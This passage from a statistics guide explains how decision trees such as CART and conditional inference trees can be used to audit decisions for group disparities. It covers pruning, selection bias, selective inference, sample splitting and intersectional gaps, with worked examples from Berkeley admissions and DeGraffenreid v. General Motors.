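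Software usually expresses λ as the *complexity parameter*, which is λ divided by the squared error before any split. For Berkeley, that error is 1,074.5. Typical values of the parameter are between 0.001 and 0.05, according to Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues, and the default in the software they used is 0.01. For Berkeley, the default makes λ 10.7 and gives a tree with three leaves and no split on sex. A value of 0.001 gives five leaves, and 0.05 gives two. Whether the tree shows the 17-point gap between women and men therefore depends on a setting that many users never change.

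The gain is small because so few women applied to A and B. If equal numbers of men and women had applied there, with the same total number of applicants and the same rates, the gain would have been about 11.3 instead of 3.6, enough to keep the split under the default setting. A low penalty for extra leaves therefore matters most to an auditor looking for disparities that affect small groups, although it also lets more chance patterns into the tree.

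Analysts usually choose λ by *cross-validation*. They divide the records into, say, ten parts. For each of a range of λ values, they grow a tree on nine parts and measure its errors on the tenth, repeating this until each part has served once as the test. They can then use the value with the lowest average error, or follow the more cautious *1-SE rule*, which accepts the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of that minimum. Both rules favor low prediction error over the whole population, so a disparity in a small group has little effect on the choice.

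When the outcome is yes or no, an analyst can set up CART to predict the more common outcome in each leaf and prune by the number of wrong predictions, but this can hide differences in rates. Without any split, the best guess for Berkeley is that everyone is rejected, which is wrong for the 1,755 people who were admitted. The first split reduces the number of wrong predictions to 1,331. No later split reduces it further, because both men and women had admission rates above 50% in each of departments A and B, and below 50% in each of C to F. The pruned tree therefore has only two leaves and doesn't show the difference between the 32% rate in departments C to E and the 6% rate in F. An auditor interested in rates should have the software treat the outcome as a number, 0 or 1, and prune by squared error.

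### Why variables with many cut-points have an advantage

CART compares the best split on each variable, and some variables have many more possible splits than others. Sex recorded in two categories has one possible split, an income variable with 1,000 distinct values has 999, and a region variable with ten unordered categories has 511.

Even if a variable is unrelated to the outcome, the groups on either side of a split will differ slightly by chance. CART selects the split with the largest difference, so a variable with hundreds of possible splits is more likely to produce a large chance difference than a variable with only one. Suppose each split on an unrelated variable has a 5% probability of exceeding some level of gain. With 20 independent splits, the probability that at least one exceeds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring cut-points on the same variable are far from independent,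 because moving a cut slightly changes the group of only a few people. The real probability for 20 cut-points is therefore lower than 64%, but still well above 5%.

This is *variable-selection bias*. *Unbiased recursive partitioning* (Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, 2004) describes it as a long-known problem of exhaustive search, which favours variables with many possible splits or many missing values. The paper points out that pruning can deal with overfitting, but the bias still seriously affects how people interpret the tree. Removing branches does not bring back a useful variable that a useless one has displaced.

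In an audit, the bias toward variables with many values tends to make disparities by protected attribute harder to find. Sex and disability status usually have few values, while income, age and postcode have many. If sex and income are about equally related to refusals, the tree is more likely to split on income.

The bias cannot explain why the Berkeley tree splits on department first. If admission had been unrelated to sex and department, splitting on sex would have gained about 0.24 on average, and the best split on department would have gained less than 1.2. The actual gains were 21.9 and 144.9. Lower in a tree, groups are small and real differences are often faint, so the bias can decide which variable is chosen.

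### Testing first and cutting second

Conditional inference trees avoid the bias by separating two decisions that CART makes together. At each group, the algorithm:

1. tests whether each variable is associated with the outcome;
2. adjusts the results for the number of variables tested;
3. stops if no variable passes the test at a chosen level, usually 5%;
4. otherwise selects the variable with the strongest evidence of association, and only then looks for the best place to cut it.

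Each test produces a *p-value*, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the variable and the outcome were unrelated. *ctree*, a guide to the software, explains that the method uses permutation tests. Such a test shuffles the outcomes among the people in the group many times and counts how often the shuffled data show an association at least as strong as the real one, though the software can use a formula to approximate the result. A variable with many values has more opportunities for chance patterns, but it has them in the shuffled data too, so it gains no advantage. The same tests determine when to stop splitting. According to another guide, by Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik, the algorithm stops when it cannot reject the hypothesis that the outcome is independent of all the variables.

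The Berkeley counts show how the two algorithms can differ. Dividing a split's gain by p(1 − p), where p is the rate before the split, gives Pearson's chi-square statistic, a standard measure of association in tables of counts. For sex among all applicants, the statistic is 21.9 / 0.2374, or 92.2, which matches the figure in the University of Toronto's *Results*. For department, it is 779. Department has a much smaller p-value than sex, even after allowing for its six categories, so it again comes first.

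Among applicants to A and B, the chi-square statistic for sex is 15.7, with a p-value of about 0.00008. Doubling the p-value because there are two variables still leaves it far below 0.05. A gap this large between the sexes would be very unlikely to arise by chance, so a conditional inference tree splits on sex. CART's default setting removes this split because it adds little to overall accuracy. The finished conditional inference tree has the same five leaves as the CART tree with a small penalty per leaf.

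A test-based rule depends heavily on the number of records. With a tenth as many applicants and the same rates, the chi-square statistic for sex in A and B would be about 1.6, with a p-value of 0.21, and the algorithm would not split the group. In a very large database, a difference between refusal rates of 20.2% and 19.8% in two groups of 500,000 people each would easily pass the test, though few auditors would care about it. Statistical significance doesn't show whether a gap is large enough to report, so the audit plan has to set a minimum.

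The tests can also miss some patterns. Neufeld and colleagues describe them as tests for a linear association between each numerical variable and the outcome. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of its youngest third of applicants, 10% of the middle third and 30% of the oldest third. If the ages are spread evenly, the slope is zero, and a test for a linear trend may miss the difference between the age groups. CART could split off the youngest or oldest third first, and then the other. An analyst who expects such a pattern can enter age in bands, so that the test compares categories instead of looking for a trend.

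Neufeld and colleagues note that conditional inference trees remain much less common than CART, but Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues recommend them for epidemiology because they are simpler to use and interpret. They are a sensible default for an audit that mixes variables such as sex and income. Their p-values apply only to the choice of each split, so a leaf's outcome rate still needs a separate check.

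### Optimal trees

Both methods are greedy, so neither is sure to find the best tree of a given size. Even the Berkeley data, with only two variables, contain an example. The four-leaf tree drawn above has a total gain of 184.6. Another tree with at most two splits on any path does slightly better:

```
All applicants: 4,526 people (38.8% admitted)
|
|-- Departments A to D: 3,228 people (48.4%)
|   |
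|   |-- Departments A and B: 1,518 people (64.0%)
|   |
|   |-- Departments C and D: 1,710 people (34.6%)
|
|-- Departments E and F: 1,298 people (14.9%)
    |
    |-- Department E: 584 people (25.2%)
    |
    |-- Department F: 714 people (6.4%)
```

The optimal tree of this depth has a total gain of 184.8. CART cannot find it because its first split has a gain of only 104.0, and CART chooses a split with a gain of 144.9 instead. The optimal tree is only trivially better than CART's, but it does not split on sex. Two trees that predict almost equally well can therefore give very different impressions of which characteristics matter. Neufeld and colleagues add that a small change in the data can drastically alter the structure of a CART tree.

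An *optimal sparse tree* is the tree with the lowest error, usually after adding a penalty for each leaf, among all trees up to a certain size. It is hard to find because there are so many trees to compare. With ten yes-or-no variables, there are 810 trees that use two questions on every path, 3.3 million that use three, and about 19 trillion that use four.

Modern algorithms avoid checking every possible tree one by one. Some use *dynamic programming*, which solves each smaller problem once and stores the answer. Renters who are new to their jobs form the same group whether the first split is on housing or on time in the job, so the algorithm needs to find the best way to divide that group only once. Others use *branch and bound*, which discards a set of trees once it can prove that none of them will beat the best tree found so far. Using a more complex model to identify which splits are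 likely to matter can also reduce running times by several orders of magnitude.

Researchers have extended these methods to penalize some errors more than others, choose treatments instead of predictions, or find the most accurate tree that satisfies a limit on disparities between groups. *Optimal Decision Trees* (van der Linden, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Delft University of Technology, covers the field's algorithms and applications.

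Many of these algorithms require yes-or-no variables, so the analyst first has to turn income into questions such as "under £20,000?" and "under £30,000?". The resulting tree is the best one for those cut-points, but better cut-points may exist between them. An optimal tree also doesn't necessarily describe the population better, because it is the best fit to one set of records, and searching trillions of trees creates many opportunities to fit noise. The practical advantage for an auditor is that if an optimal tree of a given size performs poorly on the records, no other tree of that size with the same questions will do better on them.

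### Final splits for targeting

Policymakers sometimes use a tree to decide which groups should receive help, an inspection or a warning. They set a threshold, such as a 35% risk, and target every leaf whose outcome rate is above it. CART does not use the threshold when choosing splits, so it can put the last cut in the wrong place.

*Policy Targeting with Binary Classification Trees* (Li and Wang, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose hospitals are ranked on some measure, and the probability of closure rises steadily from 0% for the first hospital to 40% for the last. A policymaker who wants to target hospitals with at least a 35% probability of closure should target the last eighth of the list. But CART always splits such a list in the middle, because that produces the largest gain. The two halves have average closure rates of 10% and 30%. Both are below 35%, so the policymaker targets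 none of the hospitals.

The remedy comes from Wang, Jiao and Wang (2025), in *Modifying Final Splits of Classification Tree for Fine-tuning Subpopulation Target*. Their method, Maximizing Distance Final Split (MDFS), grows the tree with CART as far as the last level and keeps the variable that CART chooses there. It then moves the cut-point to maximise this quantity:

```
s × |p₁ − c| + (1 − s) × |p₂ − c|
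```

Here c is the threshold, s is the share of people in the first group, and p₁ and p₂ are the outcome rates of the two groups. The score is higher when the two rates are farther from the threshold. In the hospital example, cutting in the middle scores 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.150. Cutting seven-eighths of the way along, where the risk reaches 35%, gives rates of 17.5% and 37.5% and the highest possible score, 0.156.

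The proof that MDFS finds the right place assumes that the outcome propensity crosses the threshold only once along the chosen variable. This is plausible if risk rises steadily with a variable such as debt, but it fails for age if the youngest and oldest applicants both have high risks and those in between do not. *Policy-Oriented Binary Classification* (Wang, Jiao and Wang, 2026), the published version of the work, offers two alternatives that relax the assumption. One adds a penalty to CART's usual criterion when a group's rate is close to the threshold.

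In the 2025 version, Wang and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data in which they knew everyone's outcome propensity. They varied the pattern of risk, the threshold and the limits on tree size, which gave 288 settings with 5,000 people in each sample. MDFS put fewer people on the wrong side of the threshold than CART in 87% of the settings. The improvements were mostly modest. In one of the larger ones, the share of people on the wrong side fell from 8.8% with CART to 7.5% with MDFS. In several other settings, the difference was 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points.

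They also applied both methods to records of 768 Pima women in the United States to find groups in which more than 60% had diabetes. Both methods targeted 188 women with a body mass index (BMI) above 29.95 and a glucose level above 129.5. CART also included 19 women with the same BMI range and slightly lower glucose. Of these, 11 (57.9%) had diabetes, but CART had placed them in a larger leaf with an overall rate of 60.9%. MDFS left them out and added 12 women with lower BMI and very high glucose, of whom 8 (66.7%) had diabetes. One fewer case among those 12 would have put their rate below 60%.

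Li and Wang applied CART and MDFS to data on 1,916 rural American hospitals, 153 of which closed between 2001 and 2022. With a threshold of 35%, CART targeted two groups of hospitals, both with total profit margins below −9.66%. Hospitals in the first group filled less than 17.43% of their beds. Those in the second filled more but were for-profit. MDFS found both groups and a third, made up of for-profit hospitals with better margins that took more than 63 days, on average, to collect payment. The third group is a useful lead because a hospital can run out of cash while it waits to be paid.

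The 35% threshold overstates the risk of closure, however, because the sample leaves out most yearly records of hospitals that stayed open. It contains one record for each hospital, taken from two years before closure if the hospital closed and from a randomly chosen year if it stayed open. This reduced 37,703 yearly records to 1,763, so each open hospital in the sample stands for about 21 yearly records. In a leaf where 35 of 100 hospitals closed, the 65 others represent roughly 1,390 records, so the probability that a hospital with those characteristics closes two years later is closer to 2.5%. The comparison between the two methods still holds for the sample, but a policymaker would need to correct the rates before using them to set a budget.

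## Checking that the subgroups are more than noise

Suppose the invented bank had refused applicants by lottery, so that no recorded characteristic had anything to do with the outcome. An analyst who tested 20 independent yes-or-no characteristics at the 5% level would still have a 64% chance of at least one false positive.

Searching for cut-points further raises the chance of a false finding. If each characteristic has three equal bands, such as low, middle and high income, the analyst can separate either the lowest or the highest band from the rest. In a large sample, the chance that at least one of these two overlapping comparisons passes the test is about 9%. Across 20 such characteristics, that chance rises to 85%. A numerical variable can have hundreds of cut-points, and a tree repeats the search inside every new group.

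### Why an ordinary test fails on a leaf

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the two groups before looking at the outcomes. CART instead compares many possible pairs of groups and keeps the one with the largest gain. Some pair will have the largest gain even if every difference is noise, so a large gap between the two chosen groups is weak evidence of a real difference.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. An interval's *coverage* is how often the method used to calculate it captures the true value. A 95% interval has 95% coverage only if the group was chosen without using the same data. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 200 people whose outcomes were unrelated to any of 20 variables. They grew a tree with one split and calculated an ordinary 90% interval for the average outcome in the leaf where it was higher.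 The interval contained the true average only 36% of the time.

Coverage rose to 89% when one group's true average was 1.5 standard deviations above everyone else's, and to 91% when it was 4 standard deviations above. With gaps that large, CART found roughly the right group almost every time, so there was little luck to correct for. But a gap of 1.5 standard deviations is huge for an audit. For an outcome with a 20% rate, it would be 60 percentage points.

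Deeper trees give the search more chances. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld and colleagues simulated 200 people with 10 variables and a real three-level pattern of varying strength. Ordinary 95% intervals had this coverage:

| Level in the tree | Average in one group | Gap between the two groups of a split |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 83% |
| Second | 65% | 41% |
| Third | 71% | 55% |

Widening the intervals would solve the problem if the analyst knew how much to widen them. In a simulation with 100 people, 20 noise variables and three levels of splits, an interval needed a nominal level of 99.985% to achieve 90% coverage, which made it 2.3 times as wide as a nominal 90% interval. The right factor depends on the number of variables, the depth of the tree and the true pattern of outcomes, which the analyst does not know.

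### Why extreme rates shrink on fresh data

A leaf's observed rate differs from its true rate by chance, and the highest observed rate among the leaves is usually too high. If 20 groups of 50 people all have a true refusal rate of 20%, the highest observed rate will be about 31% on average. If that group's rate is measured again in 50 new people, the expected result is 20%. Statisticians call this overestimation the *winner's curse*.

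When groups really do differ, the extreme rates shrink only part of the way. If the true rates follow a bell curve, the expected rate on fresh data is approximately:

```
m + (r − m) × A / (A + V)
```

Here r is the group's observed rate, m is the average rate across groups, A is the variance of the true rates, and V is the variance that sampling adds. Suppose the average is 20%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and one group has an observed rate of 35%. The group's expected rate on fresh data is 27% if it has 50 people and 33% if it has 500. The rates in a tree's leaves tend to shrink toward the average more than this because CART also chooses boundaries that exaggerate chance differences between groups.

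### Sample splitting

The simplest remedy is to grow the tree on one part of the records and estimate the outcome rate in each leaf on the rest. Causal tree researchers call this "honest" estimation. The chance patterns that helped select a leaf don't carry over to the second part, so ordinary confidence intervals and tests are valid there.

Suppose the auditor randomly divides the first invented bank's 1,000 records into halves. Among renters new to their jobs, the bank refused 54 of 100 in the growing half and 46 of 100 in the measuring half. The auditor should report 46%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 56%, and can mention the 54% to show how much the rate shrank.

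The analyst can try several leaf sizes, redraw the tree or discard variables without invalidating the check, as long as nobody looks at the outcomes in the measuring half. Choosing between two trees by their results in that half would bring back the original problem. All of a person's records must go in the same half, because otherwise the two halves are not independent. Both halves come from the same bank in the same year, so a successful check does not show that the pattern will hold elsewhere or later.

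Splitting the data has drawbacks. The measuring half contains only about half of each leaf, which makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide as one for the full leaf. A small leaf may have nobody in the measuring half, which leaves its rate there unknown. The tree is also worse because it is grown from fewer records. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, trees grown on half the data detected fewer of the true splits. Using more of the data to grow the tree improves it but widens the intervals.

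Each leaf is tested separately, so the chance of a false finding still grows with the number of leaves. With eight leaves and no real differences, independent tests at 5% give a 34% chance of at least one false finding. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which here makes each interval about 1.4 times as wide. Correcting for every split that CART considered would widen the intervals much more.

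### Selective inference for CART

*Selective inference* lets the analyst use all the records for both growing and testing. It corrects for the search by comparing the observed gap only with gaps that would have led CART to the same groups. For two groups created by one split, the Tree-Values method works like this:

1. Grow and prune the tree on all the records, and note the gap between the two groups' averages.
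2. Imagine changing the gap. Shift everyone's outcome in one group up by the same amount and everyone's in the other group down, so that their combined average stays the same. Leave all other outcomes alone.
3. Find every size of gap for which CART would still produce these two groups. There is no need to regrow the tree for each one, because the gain of a split is a quadratic function of the gap, and solving a set of quadratic inequalities gives the exact answer.
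4. Take the normal distribution that the gap would follow if the true averages were equal, and keep only the part that covers the gaps found in step 3.
5. Calculate the share of what remains that is at least as far from zero as the observed gap. This is the p-value.

Suppose the observed gap is 12 points with a standard error of 5. An ordinary test gives a p-value of 0.016. But suppose CART would have made this split only if the gap had been at least 10 points in either direction. Chance alone produces a gap of at least 10 points 4.6% of the time, and a gap of at least 12 points 1.6% of the time. The corrected p-value is 1.6 divided by 4.6, or about 0.36, so a gap of 12 points is unremarkable given that CART made the split. A gap of 20 points would have a corrected p-value of about 0.001.

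A similar calculation gives a confidence interval for a single leaf's average. In the simulations from the table above, Neufeld and colleagues found that their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level.

They also reanalysed the Box Lunch Study, a trial of portion sizes in which Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues had used trees to find groups with different calorie intakes. Both CART and a conditional inference tree first split the participants at a hunger score of 1.8. The conditional inference tree gave this split a p-value below 0.001, while the Tree-Values method gave 0.44. The p-values differ because the first method tests whether calorie intake is related to hunger across the whole range of scores, while the second tests whether average intake differs between the people on either side of 1.8. Intake was clearly related to hunger, but there was little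 evidence of a difference between those two groups. An auditor who wants to report a difference between two leaves needs the second kind of test.

The method assumes that outcomes are normally distributed around their true averages, with the same known variance for everyone. Yes-or-no outcomes violate this assumption because they can only be 0 or 1, whereas step 2 creates values such as 0.07, and because their variance, p(1 − p), changes with the rate p. The variance is also unknown in practice, although estimating it did little harm to coverage in the simulations. When Neufeld and colleagues tried yes-or-no outcomes unrelated to any variable, the p-values were roughly right at a rate of 50% but not at 10%. The method is therefore risky for rare events such as loan defaults, and sample splitting is the safer first choice for outcome rates.

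Its intervals can also be extremely wide. If a slightly smaller gap would have led CART to choose a different split, the data contain little information beyond what the search has already used. According to the 2026 review by Neufeld and colleagues, Kivaranovic and Leeb proved in 2021 that intervals of this general type have infinite expected width. The correction covers only a search that the analyst can write down as a fixed procedure, so it doesn't account for informal trial and error with the settings.

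### Randomized regression trees

Adding a small amount of randomness to the choice of splits can make these intervals much narrower. Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, add a random number from a normal distribution to the gain of every candidate split and choose the split with the highest total. A split with a much larger gain than the others is still usually chosen, but when the largest gains are close, one of the slightly smaller ones may be chosen instead.

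With the added noise, each possible gap has some probability of reproducing the tree, whereas without it a gap either reproduces the tree or does not. The analyst can calculate this probability because the distribution of the noise is known. The correction then uses these probabilities to weight the possible gaps, instead of keeping some and discarding the rest. A result therefore still carries information when the chosen split only narrowly beat another.

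In simulations with normal outcomes, the method achieved roughly its intended coverage of 90%, with much shorter intervals than Tree-Values. Bakshi and colleagues then applied both methods to patients waiting for mental health care, using survey answers and data from wearable devices to predict a depression score that runs from 0 to 27. With 300 patients, the intervals for leaf averages averaged 9.3 points long, compared with 20.5 for Tree-Values. With a subsample of 225 patients, they averaged 12.4 points, compared with 80.5 for Tree-Values. Intervals of 80.5 points are useless because they are about three times as long as the whole scale, and even a 9.3-point interval can span several levels of severity.

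The theory again assumes normally distributed outcomes, and the method does not yet cover classification trees. Two auditors with the same records and settings can get different trees because the method adds random noise. An auditor should fix the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor could rerun the program until it produced a convenient tree.

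### Bounds for groups fixed in advance

Another approach is to list the groups before looking at the outcomes and calculate bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability. The bounds remain valid whichever group the auditor then picks from the list, even if the auditor picks it because its rate looks alarming. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) does this with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing records from the existing file with replacement. For each new sample, the method calculates how far every group's disparity has moved from its original value, adjusts for group size, and records the largest movement. After hundreds of samples, the distribution of these largest movements determines how wide the bounds must be.

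They tested the method on simulated data with between 100 and 1,600 records. The bounds were meant to all be correct at once 90% of the time, and they were in 81% to 91% of trials, with the best results generally in larger samples. In small samples, the bounds were often too wide to be useful. One experiment used them to confirm which of 55 overlapping groups had a prediction error below a set limit. With 100 records, the bounds confirmed 15% of the groups that truly met the limit, and with 1,600 records they confirmed 74%.

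In principle, the list can include every leaf that a tree might produce. Ten yes-or-no characteristics allow 59,049 descriptions, as calculated earlier. A Bonferroni correction for that many groups makes each interval about 2.5 times as wide, so the margin for a leaf of 100 people with a 20% rate grows from 8 points to about 20. The bootstrap can give narrower intervals because it accounts for the overlap between groups.

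Intervals that are reliable on average across all audits can be less reliable for the particular group that won. The 2026 review simulated a contest in which one candidate was truly better than the rest. Bonferroni intervals intended to have 90% coverage contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% when the wrong candidate had won, which is when an auditor most needs a warning. Sample splitting and Tree-Values keep the intended coverage whichever group is selected, provided their assumptions hold.

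For very large collections of groups, Cherian and Candès recommend growing a tree on one part of the records and testing its leaves on the other. They also suggest controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a standard way to do this. Suppose six leaves have p-values of 0.004, 0.020, 0.045, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.80, and the auditor accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The auditor compares the smallest p-value with 10% × 1/6, the next with 10% × 2/6, and so on. The third, 0.045, is the last to fall below its limit, 0.05, so the auditor flags the first three leaves. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would flag only the first. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits audits where each flag leads to further investigation and a false alarm does little harm.

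### Small leaves and missed disparities

Even when nobody has searched for it, a small group gives an imprecise rate. The 95% margin of error for a rate p measured in n people is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 20%, this gives:

| People in the leaf | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | 16 points |
| 50 | 11 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,600 | 2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The formula is unreliable when a leaf has very few outcomes. If the bank refused none of 20 people, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a group with a true refusal rate of 14% would also have no refusals among 20 people about 5% of the time. Statistical software can calculate exact intervals for such cases.

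Comparing two leaves is harder still, because both rates are uncertain. Suppose the bank's true refusal rates are 20% for one group and 30% for another, and the auditor has 50 people from each. A test at the 5% level would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the difference, which is called the test's *power*. Reaching 80% power would take about 290 people in each group.

The smaller audit will therefore probably give a non-significant result even if the 10-point disparity is real. If the observed rates are 20% and 24%, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −12 to +20 points. This interval includes both zero and a gap twice the 10-point minimum in the audit plan, so it would be wrong to report that the bank treats the two groups equally. That claim would require the whole interval to lie within a range that the auditor had already judged too small to matter.

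*KAISEN* shows how much statistical significance depends on power. It ran synthetic tests of 16 disease models, compared error rates across 15 patient characteristics, and counted how often each characteristic showed a significant gap. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of the gap, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The correlation rose to 0.78 when each gap was divided by the smallest gap the test could reliably detect. Ranking disparities by p-value can therefore put a modest gap in a large group ahead of a severe one in a small group.

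A better test starts from the smallest gap that matters. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, set a tolerance in advance and calculate a lower confidence bound for the disparity. Take a tolerance of 5 points and a leaf whose observed rate is 32%, compared with a known reference rate of 20%. A simple normal approximation, with a one-sided 95% bound, gives different conclusions for the same 12-point gap:

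| People in the leaf | Lower bound for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 7 points | The disparity exceeds the tolerance |
| 87 | 4 points | There is a disparity, but it may be within the tolerance |
| 34 | Below 0 | The evidence does not establish a disparity |

The last two results do not show that the bank met the tolerance. Showing that would require an upper bound below 5 points, and both best estimates are well above 5 points.

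Tang and colleagues also distinguish between certifying a violation and screening for possible ones. A regulator about to impose a fine should use a rule that seldom flags a bank wrongly, while a bank checking its own model may prefer one that gives more false alarms but misses fewer real problems. The audit plan should state which rule applies, because switching to the more convenient one afterwards is another form of searching.

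### Unstable and near-equal trees

A leaf can have a real and well-measured disparity even though the tree around it is partly arbitrary. Suppose a third invented bank has these records:

| Applicants | Number | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| New to job, low savings | 400 | 160 (40%) |
| New to job, high savings | 100 | 22 (22%) |
| Longer in job, low savings | 100 | 18 (18%) |
| Longer in job, high savings | 400 | 40 (10%) |

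Splitting by time in the job has a gain of 15.4, compared with 13.5 for savings, so CART splits by time in the job first. The choice depends on the 200 people in the middle two rows, where the counts are 22 and 18. If the auditor draws 1,000 records from this file with replacement and grows a new tree, savings will come first about a quarter of the time.

With the default pruning described earlier, the two possible trees are:

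```
Time in job first
All applicants: 1,000 people, 240 refusals (24%)
|-- Longer in job: 500 people, 58 refusals (12%)
|-- New to job: 500 people, 182 refusals (36%)
    |-- High savings: 100 people, 22 refusals (22%)
    |-- Low savings: 400 people, 160 refusals (40%)

Savings first
All applicants: 1,000 people, 240 refusals (24%)
|-- High savings: 500 people, 62 refusals (12%)
|-- Low savings: 500 people, 178 refusals (36%)
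    |-- Longer in job: 100 people, 18 refusals (18%)
    |-- New to job: 400 people, 160 refusals (40%)
```

Both trees contain the same 400 people with a refusal rate of 40%, and that group is the finding worth reporting. A reader who saw only the first tree might conclude that time in the job matters most, or savings if they saw only the second, but there is little reason in the records to prefer either conclusion.

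The total squared errors of these trees differ by only 0.4%. The set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best is called a *Rashomon set*, and it can contain many trees when variables are correlated. In the Berkeley example, one of two nearly equal trees split on sex and the other did not. Whether the one tree that the software prints splits on a protected attribute is therefore poor evidence about whether outcomes differ by that attribute.

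For small trees with yes-or-no questions, specialised algorithms can list the entire Rashomon set. A simpler check is to grow a few hundred trees on resampled records and count how often each variable is used for the first split and how often each important group reappears. The groups' descriptions rarely match exactly, since a cut-point may move from 24 months to 22, so the auditor needs a rule for when two groups count as the same. For example, the rule could require that at least 80% of the people who belong to at least one of the groups belong to both.

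A group that disappears in most resamples should not be reported as a main finding, but one that keeps appearing may still be noise, because resampled records come from the original file and repeat its chance patterns. Neufeld and colleagues tested a method that uses resampling to adjust the width of confidence intervals for leaves. In data with no real pattern, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 54% to 75% of the time. Resampling measures how sensitive the tree is to the particular records in the file. Checking whether a disparity is real still requires outcomes that were not used in the search.

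For the first invented bank, a report might read:

In records not used to grow the tree, the bank refused 46 of 100 renters new to their jobs (46%) and 54 of the 400 other applicants (14%). The gap is 33 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 43. A similar group appeared in 170 of 200 trees grown on resampled records. The first split was on time in the job in 120 of the 200 trees and on housing in 60, so the order of the splits is not a reliable ranking of importance.

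### Checklist

- State how many variables, outcomes and tree settings the search covered.
- Measure each leaf in records that the search did not use, and report the number of people, the number of outcomes and an interval.
- If all the records went into growing the tree, name the correction and say whether its assumptions suit a yes-or-no outcome.
- Correct for the number of leaves tested.
- Compare each gap with the minimum set in the audit plan, and call a result inconclusive if the interval includes both trivial and important gaps.
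- Report how often the main groups and the first split recur in resampled data.
- Compare protected groups directly, whether or not the tree splits on them.

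## Finding groups that receive different decisions

An auditor grows decision trees on one part of the records, uses another part to measure the outcome rate in each leaf, and reports the groups with unusually high or low rates. This works well when at least one characteristic shows a gap by itself. It can fail when a disparity affects only people with a particular combination of two characteristics, because a greedy algorithm selects the first split before evaluating the second.

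### Disparities at an intersection

An *intersectional disparity* is a gap that affects people with a particular combination of characteristics. The idea comes from law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors over layoffs at its St. Louis plant. The company laid off its newest employees first, and the women argued that this rule prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination.

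The figures here come from the 1977 ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* by the Eighth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. Before 1970, General Motors had employed only one Black woman at the plant, as a janitor. Between 1970 and 1973, it hired 154 Black women for production work. In January 1974, it laid off workers hired after May 24, 1968, cutting the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. About a quarter of all workers lost their jobs, including every Black woman in production.

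The trial court had ruled in 1976 that the women could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It found no past sex discrimination that the layoff rule could prolong, partly because the company had hired women before 1964. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The Eighth Circuit did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds.

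*Locating disparities in machine learning* (von Zahn, Hinz and Feuerriegel, 2023) describes the case as one in which neither race nor sex alone showed a disparity, because General Motors hired Black men for the production line and white women as clerks. But according to the court, until May 1970 the company kept women out of assembly-line work except where it could send them home after nine hours without disrupting production. A simple comparison of men and women on the line would therefore also have shown a large gap.

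The choice of variables would have mattered in an audit of these layoffs. A tree that could split on hiring date would divide the workers at May 1968, into a leaf where nearly everyone lost their job and another where nearly everyone kept it. Splitting either leaf by race or sex would improve the predictions very little. The disparity would appear in a tree that could split only on race and sex, or in one that predicted hiring instead of layoffs.

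The problem for a greedy tree is clearest when the gaps cancel exactly. Suppose a bank has these records:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 75 of 250 refused (30%) | 25 of 250 refused (10%) | 20% |
| White applicants | 25 of 250 refused (10%) | 75 of 250 refused (30%) | 20% |
| Both races | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Splitting by race or sex alone has a gain of zero, so CART with its default setting would stop at the first step. A conditional inference tree would stop there too, because neither variable by itself is associated with refusal. But splitting by both has a total gain of 10, more than enough to survive pruning. Real counts rarely balance exactly, but CART may still split by income first because it is biased towards variables with many cut-points.

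An auditor who already suspects that decisions differ by combination of race and gender can give the tree a single variable with four categories: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. CART then separates Black women and white men from the other two groups in one split, with a gain of 10. Combining attributes this way becomes impractical when there are many of them.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed that a model can look fair on each attribute while treating combinations very differently. Their example is a model that accepts only Black men and white women. They proposed judging a model by its worst group, using this score:

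```
Score = group's share of the population × |overall rate − group's rate|
```

The auditor sets a limit, and the model passes if no group in a chosen collection scores above it. In the bank's table, Black applicants as a whole score zero, while Black women score 0.25 × 0.10, or 0.025.

Because the score is proportional to the group's size, a model can pass even when its decisions are very unfavourable to a small group. If a bank refused 20% of all applicants but refused everyone in a group that made up 1% of them, that group would score only 0.008 and pass a limit of 0.01. This small group ranks below the 250 Black women on this score but above them on CART's gain. Among 1,000 applicants, separating the small group's ten members from everyone else gains 6.5, while separating the 250 Black women gains 3.3. An auditor's choice of score therefore partly determines which group appears worst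 treated.

### Starting from a protected attribute

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) avoids the cancellation problem by having the auditor name a protected attribute at the start. The auditor also chooses an outcome and the characteristics that can define groups. FairTest then grows a tree. At each step, it chooses the split that produces the strongest association between the protected attribute and the outcome within the new groups, instead of looking for groups with high or low outcome rates. It measures these associations again in separate records and corrects for the number of groups tested.

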